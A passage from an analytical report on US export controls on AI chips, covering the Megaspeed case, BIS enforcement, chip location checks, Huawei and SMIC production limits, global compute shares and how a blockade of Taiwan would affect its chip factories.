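The rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the computing power. Suppliers that rely on the exemption for American-headquartered buyers must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That exemption doesn't appear to extend to the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence but still needs permission to rent large numbers of them to a Chinese customer. If smugglers move to other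 countries, the commerce secretary can add those countries to the list.

The rule seems not to cover data centres in the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would matter most for those data centres.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The Singapore company Megaspeed built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US officials suspect that it also passed chips on to China, but Megaspeed has denied breaking export rules.

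Megaspeed is under suspicion partly because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's records of the company's sites covered only about 86,000, according to press reporting cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 could be in China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or with another owner. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

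Megaspeed's ownership is also under scrutiny. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that studies illicit trade through public records, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If a Chinese parent company controlled Megaspeed, Megaspeed would have needed licences for chips that it bought as an ordinary Singapore company. But renting chips to Chinese customers was generally legal at the time, so having such customers doesn't prove that Megaspeed broke the law.

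The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. She reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had pushed for action on Megaspeed for months and that Commerce had obstructed it.

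### Singapore, Malaysia and Beijing

Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies that used their ties to Singapore to evade them. That year, its authorities arrested three people and charged them with fraud over AI servers worth $390 million. Police have also been investigating Megaspeed under local law.

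This middle position is now harder to keep, because BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules. Malaysia has already moved closer to the US approach. In 2025 it began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips, and its customs officers can now seize a shipment without proving a breach of US law.

Beijing has long accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security to hold back Chinese companies. It has little reason to help American investigators, but it doesn't fully welcome smuggled chips either. In October 2025, when the government wanted companies to buy from Huawei, Chinese customs stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. Renting computing power abroad lets China's AI companies use Nvidia chips without an import that Beijing might block.

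### Can BIS enforce the rule?

In 2025, BIS had a budget of about $191 million and one export control officer to cover South-East Asia and Australia. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth about 13 times that budget. Under the new rule, BIS also receives licence applications from five more countries and, in principle, customer records from data centres worldwide.

The Commerce Department, which has to decide how strictly to enforce the rule, may also be reluctant to do so. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw as a sign that Commerce had resisted it "to the bitter end", TechSpot reports.

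It is also hard to prove that a supplier knew how its chips would be used. Under BIS's regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to ask questions. But a chipmaker may sell to a server company, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to a reseller with a customer in Shanghai. The chipmaker could honestly know nothing about that customer, who might not sign up until two years after the sale. The data-centre operator is then a more realistic target for enforcement, but it may have no office or assets in the United States.

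BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legality of older data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to worry about the claims.

Lawful operators will bear much of the cost. Wise (2026), a partner at the law firm Crowell, expected the bill on remote access to require records of individual transactions and closer checks on customers, and the November rule creates similar needs. Wang (2026) expected more compliance work for cloud and data-centre companies in South-East Asia. A large American provider can spread that cost over thousands of customers and is exempt from the five-country licence, while a small Malaysian competitor has neither advantage. The rule may therefore push business towards American companies even where nobody suspects diversion.

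The case for accepting these costs is that Washington otherwise knows little about what Chinese companies do with American chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that some form of customer identification is necessary even to find out how companies are evading the existing controls. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can get around such checks by dividing its work among several others.

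### Checking where a chip is

Export controls don't themselves provide a way to detect diversion after a sale, as Ansari also notes. An inspector can visit a data centre, but that only proves where the chips were that day. A location check would let the chip's maker or the government verify where the chips are at any time.

In the most common proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres:

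maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, within 3 milliseconds, that proves it is within 450 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look further away, but can't make it look nearer without copying its key. A slow network can also delay the reply from an honest owner's chip, so a late reply is only a reason to investigate.

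The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. A congressional committee has recommended passing it, but it has not become law. Nvidia has built location software for its customers, but it is optional, and a smuggler would not install it. The company opposes mandatory tracking and shutdown functions, partly because foreign buyers might stop trusting its chips. Chinese regulators' suspicions about the H20 had already pointed to this risk.

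Location checks could have helped establish where Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs were. They would not stop customers in China from renting chips abroad, because a customer in Beijing may still be using a chip that is confirmed to be in Johor.

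## What China can make itself, and how AI compute is divided today

Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia chips mostly turn to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the most common Chinese AI chips. Huawei designs them and increasingly relies on SMIC to make the processor dies. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes partly from old foreign stocks and partly from CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory used to build HBM. Each Ascend needs both dies and memory, so whichever is scarcer limits how many Huawei can finish.

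### Fine patterns without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines. It prints its finest layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about 14 times that of EUV. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to produce a finer image. Even so, a single exposure can't print lines much closer than 80 nanometres apart, and the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need lines about 40 nanometres apart. SMIC therefore splits each of these layers into two or more coarser patterns and prints them one after another, a technique called multiple patterning.

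TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, so the method works. But every extra pass takes machine time, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the layer. Both problems get worse at 5 nanometres, which is why TSMC had switched to EUV by that generation.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies SMIC's newest process, N+3, in a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and describes the process as a development of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. Tom's Hardware reports that one of the firm's analysts said N+3 was still "substantially less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung and expected problems with yield, the share of dies that work. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* That is denser than TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, at about 91 million, but only half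 as dense as the process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. Yet in February 2026 Nikkei's sources put national output at fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The difference between installed capacity and actual output may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production too, though heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

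### The equipment controls

Controls on chipmaking machines are older than those on AI chips. From 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and ASML has never delivered one there. In October 2022 BIS restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence, so some American engineers had to leave their jobs in China almost immediately.

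BIS could not easily do this alone, because a Chinese factory can replace many American machines with Japanese or Dutch ones. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion machines that September. In December 2024 BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more equipment made abroad, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

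All three governments still let Chinese companies buy a good deal of chipmaking equipment. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, mostly from less advanced DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). With enough passes, a machine sold for 28-nanometre work can also print parts of a 7-nanometre chip, so it matters a lot which factory gets the machine. SMIC also bought much of its equipment before the rules took effect.

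### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun to make immersion DUV machines. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. Chinese toolmakers do better in etching and deposition. James reports that they outsell the American company KLA there, but this is weak evidence of their strength because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment.

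A few domestic DUV machines would mostly serve as insurance. If Western governments stopped ASML from servicing the machines it has already sold, SMIC would have another supplier, but it would still be using multiple patterning.

A laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using parts from older ASML systems. The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised by TrendForce (2025). The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

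In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source, which it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that its output is 15 watts. A dimmer source has to expose each wafer for longer, and ASML needed about 250 watts before its machines were fast enough for mass production. Its newer machines have roughly twice that. Langdao Silex promised a commercial product in three to five years, but a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

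Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul suspected that China's EUV announcements were meant partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. He recalled that China had earlier announced a DUV machine that, as far as he knew, never went into mass production. The experts may be too pessimistic, since China can hire former ASML engineers and copy a design that already works. But ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to chips on sale, and if China made its first working chip in 2028 or 2030, it would still need years to improve speed and reliability. SMIC will probably have to rely on DUV for the rest of the decade.

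### Memory and packaging

Chinese companies anticipated the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stockpiled about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, in the last months before the rule. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei and expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026.

CXMT is supposed to replace them. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expected CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. CXMT gets far fewer usable stacks from each wafer than SK Hynix does, because one bad layer can spoil a stack and CXMT has had little practice.

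Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts CXMT one generation behind, with the company shipping a type of HBM called HBM3E in 2026, two years after SK Hynix. Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, so Futurum's estimate looks too optimistic. Downing also notes that Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand and doesn't name the manufacturer.

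Packaging is less of a problem for China. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and most of the machines for joining dies directly to each other are outside the export controls. US allies don't always match the controls that do exist. For example, according to Epoch AI, American rules cover Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical channels that connect stacked chips, but Tokyo Electron's remain available.

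Huawei wants to use this strength to get around its lithography problem. It plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, and says this made its 2026 phone chip 54 percent denser. A phone chip is small and uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds, so heat and yield are much harder to manage in an AI chip. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship a stacked AI chip in 2028, made from much denser layers.

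### From wafers to finished chips

The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's strongest chip for 2026, shows how these limits combine. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and, in the smaller version, four stacks of HBM. This example assumes SMIC allocates 10,000 wafers a month to the chip.

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer 300 millimetres across is roughly the wafer's area divided by the die's, minus a correction for the partial dies at the edge. With A as the area of a die in square millimetres:

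dies per wafer = (π × 150² ÷ A) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2A))

For a 400-square-millimetre die that is 177 − 33, or about 143. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that one defect kills a die:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

SMIC doesn't publish its yield. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies. The lower yield of large dies is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies so much smaller than those of its predecessor, the 910C.

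We assume that China makes 1.2 million memory stacks in the year and that one package in five fails. We chose the stack count to match Epoch AI's estimate of how many 950DTs Chinese memory can support.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in a year | 10,000 × 12 | 120,000 |
| Working dies per wafer | 143 × 35% | about 50 |
| Pairs of working dies | 120,000 × 50 ÷ 2 | 3 million |
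| Sets of four memory stacks | 1.2 million ÷ 4 | 300,000 |
| Chips that survive packaging | 300,000 × 80% | 240,000 |

In this example, SMIC could supply ten times as many dies as Huawei has memory for. The 240,000 chips need only 12,000 wafers, a little over a month's supply. Huawei could make twice as many 950DTs if it had twice the memory, but more wafers from SMIC would add none. If Downing is right about how little HBM Chinese factories were making in November, even 240,000 may be too high for 2026.

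That doesn't mean SMIC has wafers to spare. On the same assumptions, all the Ascends that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month if SMIC made every die, and 40 million phone processors would take another 10,000. Together they would use everything that Nikkei's sources think China makes, but only about a third of SemiAnalysis's figure. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat SMIC's capacity as the immediate problem for Huawei's rivals, which fits the lower estimate better. (Real yields for AI chips are probably higher than in this model, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.)

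Huawei has found a way to sell more processors than its HBM allows. The 950PR has the same dies as the 950DT but a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in quantity. It suits the first stage of answering a question, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once, better than the second, in which it writes the answer word by word and has to fetch its weights from memory again and again. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 looks like this:

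| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one in six of Huawei's Ascend AI chips has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI says its figures for smuggled memory are highly speculative, but its total of 1.5 million Ascend chips agrees with the number Huawei reportedly expected to ship.

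### Huawei against Nvidia

Those 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

For 2028, Epoch AI forecasts about 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei and nearly 100 million from Nvidia, which puts Huawei's share at roughly 1 percent. This forecast counts only chips with Chinese HBM, so it isn't comparable with the 4 percent figure. On the same basis, Huawei's share in 2026 is about half a percent. Huawei's production with Chinese HBM would therefore grow faster than Nvidia's production, but from almost nothing. Whether Huawei's total share falls depends on how much foreign or slower memory it can still use.

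A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, which argues for keeping the controls, similarly puts Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It uses much higher chip counts, up to four million Ascends in 2027, so its conclusion doesn't depend on Huawei failing to expand production.

More optimistic figures usually measure something else. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, but a die is of little use without memory. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. That is a share of a market from which Nvidia has largely disappeared. The same article places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The ratings seem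 to differ because of numerical precision, since the 950PR's 4-bit speed is about the same as the H100's 8-bit speed.

Forkast reports a forecast that Chinese capacity will exceed all Chinese demand by 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the memory figures unless demand stays very low. Even under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, which include an 18-fold rise in China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers by 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, fewer than Nvidia alone is making in 2026.

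Huawei may do somewhat better than Epoch AI expects. It has moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum*, a Global Times article (Ma, 2026). It also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which Epoch AI considers Huawei's most competitive area. Huawei's current system has 384 chips and its next is planned to have 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. These connections reduce the time that chips spend waiting for data, but they don't add computing power, and Huawei's software still wastes a lot of it. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

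### Who owns the world's AI compute

At the end of 2025 Google owned chips worth about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That puts the global stock at about 20 million. The five largest American cloud and internet companies together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. The other amounts here follow from these shares:

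| Owner, end of 2025 | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | about 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 46% | about 9 million |
| All Chinese companies | just over 5% | about 1 million |
| Everyone else | about 24% | about 5 million |

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for them would raise it to about 1.7 million, or between 8 and 9 percent. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could matter more than everything else. The data cover only five chip brands, and Huawei is the only Chinese one, so chips from Cambricon, Baidu and other Chinese designers are missing too.

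A newer Epoch AI estimate, published in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and counts chips by where they are instead of who owns them. By that measure, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Chinese customs may record some smuggled servers on arrival, which would help explain why the China figure is higher. The evidence supports only a rough range of 5 to 10 percent for China's share.

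China's share has been falling, and it probably fell further in 2026. Nvidia's output for the year is larger than the world stock at the end of 2025, and few of those new chips have legally reached China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 alone now has about as much computing power as all Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

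### How much of the gap comes from the controls

Nvidia says Chinese customers provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue before the controls. If they had kept the same share of the world's AI chips, they would have owned 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 1 to 2 million. The five American companies would still have had about three times as many.

This crude comparison probably overstates the effect of the controls. American spending on AI took off in 2023, just after the first controls, so China's share would have shrunk even under free trade. Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI reports that the six leading ones earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They might earn more if they had better chips, so this gap may also be partly due to the controls.

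Beijing is also responsible for part of the gap. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more than half as much computing power as Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

The controls explain more of the gap in manufacturing than of the gap in purchases. Even without them, SMIC would not have caught up quickly, because it was about four years behind TSMC when it started making 14-nanometre chips in 2019. But it could have bought EUV machines, and Huawei could have kept buying Korean memory and ordering chips from TSMC. China can't easily make up for losing any of these by spending more.

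### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The five American companies own about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, a gap equal to nearly three years of growth at that rate. The best Chinese models are behind by months, rather than the roughly three years you would expect if computing power were all that mattered.

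One reason is that the national totals don't show how much compute goes into a single model. Google and Meta use many of their chips for search, advertising and recommendations, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A Chinese developer that puts most of its chips into one training run can come much closer to an American rival than the national totals suggest, and it can also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or elsewhere.

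Matching an existing model also costs less than being the first to reach its level. The first company pays for many failed experiments, while later ones know the goal is possible and can often read how others got there. Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and study, so one company's improvements soon reach the others. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how scarce compute has also pushed them towards efficient designs.

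Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, may also help. It takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation, but it can help a company stay close behind the leading models and does little to help it overtake them.

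Chinese chips explain little of the success so far. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had also used them for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't say which part. This matters because the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words, needs far more computing power than the fine-tuning that follows.

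The shortage of chips shows more clearly after training, when a company needs chips to serve its users and run the experiments that lead to its next model. A model's test scores don't measure the company's capacity to do either. The shortage may also get worse. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train, and experts expect some models to need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Efficiency gains don't cancel a shortage on that scale, since American companies can use the same techniques on more chips.

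### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics say the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. IO+, a Dutch technology site, argues that cutting China off works only for a while, because China will build what it can't buy. SMIC's results support this up to a point. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $3 billion, up 36 percent from a year earlier. Its profit nearly tripled, and its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) attributes SMIC's strong position to the sanctions, which have given it AI customers with no other supplier.

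Some of that growth has little to do with AI processors. In the third quarter SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited stronger demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which go into AI servers but don't need a 7-nanometre process. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), which reports his remarks, also quotes industry observers who call the move to Chinese chips irreversible, whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, lifting the controls now would not stop the change, though the controls may have sped it up.

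Defenders of the controls add that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. But it lacked willing customers. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's. The controls gave them a reason, and Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases now do the same.

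High-bandwidth memory is the critics' best example. CXMT had little reason to hurry while Samsung was selling to Chinese customers, and it now plans a 20-fold expansion in three years. Defenders can reply that Epoch AI's forecast of 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 already assumes this expansion. The controls have probably sped up China's progress toward making good AI chips without foreign memory or machines, but they also leave its AI companies with far fewer chips until it gets there. Which effect matters more depends largely on how important the next few years of AI development are compared with the 2030s.

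## What a blockade, an invasion or a political settlement would do to the factories

Nvidia's large production lead over Huawei depends on factories in Taiwan continuing to run and sell to American customers. That could change in four ways. China could impose a customs quarantine, in which its coast guard inspects ships bound for Taiwan and turns some back. It could blockade the island and stop nearly all traffic, or it could invade. Taiwan could also accept some Chinese authority in a settlement, either freely or because it could no longer hold out.

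Only an invasion is likely to damage the factories directly. But an undamaged factory stops if it runs out of electricity or an essential chemical, or if its engineers stay at home.

### What the factories need from abroad

Electricity is the factories' weakest point. Taiwan produces only 4.2 percent of the energy it uses, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. TSMC uses 9 percent of the island's electricity, and CSIS expects that share to reach 15 percent around 2030. The stock levels below come from CSIS and the Taipei Times (2026), whose figures differ slightly.

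| Source of electricity | Share in 2025 | Stock reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% | 10 to 12 days |
| Coal | 35% | 40 days to about seven weeks |
| Renewables | 13% | None needed |
| Nuclear | 1% | Last reactor closed in May 2025 |
| Oil and other | about 3% | 140 to 150 days of oil |

Taiwan imports its natural gas in liquid form (LNG), which has to be kept at about −160°C in special tanks, so large reserves are expensive. The law will require a 14-day supply by 2027. Taiwan's big oil reserve doesn't help much because few of its power stations burn oil.

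According to *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), a report on 26 war games at CSIS, a 12-day stock of gas for Taiwan is a billion cubic metres. Taiwan therefore uses about 83 million cubic metres a day, slightly less than one large tanker delivers. If China detained a dozen tankers, Taiwan would be close to running out.

The factories' other supplies include helium for cooling, as well as hazardous gases and liquids. These are much less bulky, and some could come by air. The factories also need spare parts and visits from foreign equipment engineers, who would probably be among the first to leave in a crisis.

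Taiwan had a partial test of how it would cope with a blockade in 2026, when the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar had been supplying about a third of Taiwan's LNG and was also a major source of helium. The government spent an extra $620 million on gas from other sellers, and officials said the United States could supply helium instead, as TVBS News reported. One analyst thought TSMC had enough helium for several months, according to *Taiwan chip industry urges helium and natural gas stockpiles, backs nuclear restarts*, from the components dealer IBS Electronics. TSMC expected no significant effect and later reported record sales. But Taiwan's chip industry association asked the government to secure more sources of energy and critical materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, LNG*. Taiwan had lost one supplier and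 could buy from others, which it couldn't do in a blockade.

### A customs quarantine

Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, explains in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. Because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, it could present a quarantine's inspections as ordinary policing. Swift suggested that Beijing could even justify them by alleging a breach of Chinese law on chipmaking or chip exports.

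If shipping companies cooperated, their ships would stop for inspection and then continue to Taiwan. Fuel would arrive late, but staff would still go to work and TSMC's output would hardly change. However, Chinese officials could choose which cargo got through, such as by holding up replacement parts for an ASML machine while letting food and gas pass. They could try the same with air freight, which carries most finished chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks China might require aircraft approaching Taiwan to declare their cargo or land in China first.

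Beijing could also tighten the inspections gradually. The Hoover Institution describes a quarantine that begins by blocking weapons, extends to more and more trade, and ends as a siege that also cuts off food and fuel.

The factories would be in trouble much sooner if Taiwan refused inspection. In one of the CSIS games, Chinese coast guard and militia crews boarded ships without opening fire, while Taiwan's forces stayed in their own waters and the United States did not intervene. Only 13 percent of the ships got through. Taiwan's players held back seven LNG tankers to send together, and China seized five of them. The other two delivered their gas, but China captured them on the way out.

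Other countries might be slow to help. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities said at the CSIS launch that diverting ships a little further out to sea isn't an existential threat for most countries. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, written with the German Marshall Fund, assumes a better outcome, in which American warships escort merchant ships through the quarantine without incident and both sides back down after several weeks. Taiwan's gas would run out before then without deliveries, so whether the factories kept running would depend on how quickly the escorts arrived.

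### A full blockade

Cancian's team also calculated what would happen if no supplies reached Taiwan. In this model, the government gives chip factories priority for electricity until the shortage threatens people's health and safety.

| Week | Electricity, compared with normal | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal, apart from voluntary savings | Normal |
| 3, gas used up | 73% | Normal, while most other manufacturing halves |
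| 9, coal used up | 24% | Practically stopped |
| 21, oil used up | 17% | Stopped |

This timetable is probably too slow for 2026, because the team assumed that Taiwan's last nuclear plant was still running. In another version, with no nuclear power and more gas in place of coal, chip production halves in week 3 and most economic activity stops by week 7. Taiwan has already moved some way towards that energy mix. With two more weeks of fuel and strict rationing, though, chip production doesn't halve until week 12.

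Some Taiwanese estimates sound more hopeful. CSIS reports that, according to a government-backed research institute, the island could last more than 40 days without imports. Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* describes a model by a researcher named Chao in which renewables and stored fuel provide a third of normal electricity for a year. But TSMC normally uses more than a quarter of that amount. Chao also assumes that Taiwan meets its 2027 renewables target, which would mean roughly doubling their share from 2025.

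Taiwan could physically keep TSMC running for longer than the CSIS model suggests, because renewables produce more electricity on average than the company uses, but households would have to go without power. Taiwan's authorities favoured the chip complexes during power shortages in 2017 and 2021, according to Oxford Economics research in Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages*. Those shortages were brief, and a government would find it much harder to make the same choice for months. In the CSIS model, the government instead favours other users, and electronics factories get only 8 percent of their normal supply when total power falls to 20 percent.

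Even with enough electricity, TSMC would need to fly its chips out and hazardous chemicals in. At about 130 grams each, 100,000 bare wafers weigh 13 tonnes, much less than a large cargo plane can carry. The CSIS timetable assumes that these flights continue. Bloomberg Economics assumes that chips can't leave or that the materials to make them can't get in, and expects the world's chip inventories to run down within weeks. During the first two months, the flights could matter more to foreign buyers than the coal stocks.

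Ordinary shipping would stop almost at once. The experts Cancian's team interviewed all said that commercial lines would obey a Chinese notice to stay away. Most charter contracts also end insurance in the affected area if any two permanent members of the UN Security Council go to war, so an American intervention could remove the insurance that was left. In March 2026 President Trump offered escorts and insurance to ships in the Gulf, but few shipping companies had responded when RUSI's *Gulf War III is a Warning* appeared.

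Taiwan and the United States would then have to run their own ships from Japan. In the CSIS war games, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 percent of the ships bound for Taiwan when American forces stayed out. In one game with American escorts, electricity dropped to 35 percent of normal and recovered within 20 weeks, but the two allies lost more than a hundred merchant ships. The CSIS model assumes that chip and electronics factories lose 44 percent of their electricity when Taiwan's total power falls to 40 percent of normal. Even a blockade that failed could therefore halve chip output for some weeks.

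### How long a stopped factory stays stopped

In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, said on the All-In Podcast that a fab that shuts down in a blackout "cannot resume operations for 90 days". He predicted that if China cut Taiwan's energy supplies, the result would be more damaging than the Great Depression.

Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry said that nearly all the island's chip companies kept operating after major earthquakes in 1999 and 2024. It also pointed to more varied sources of oil and gas, and said the state power company had kept more than 10 percent of its operating capacity in reserve on 342 days of 2025.

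The ministry's examples show that the industry copes well with short emergencies, but they don't address Gelsinger's point. Spare generating capacity is useless without fuel, and buying gas from more countries doesn't help if tankers can't dock.

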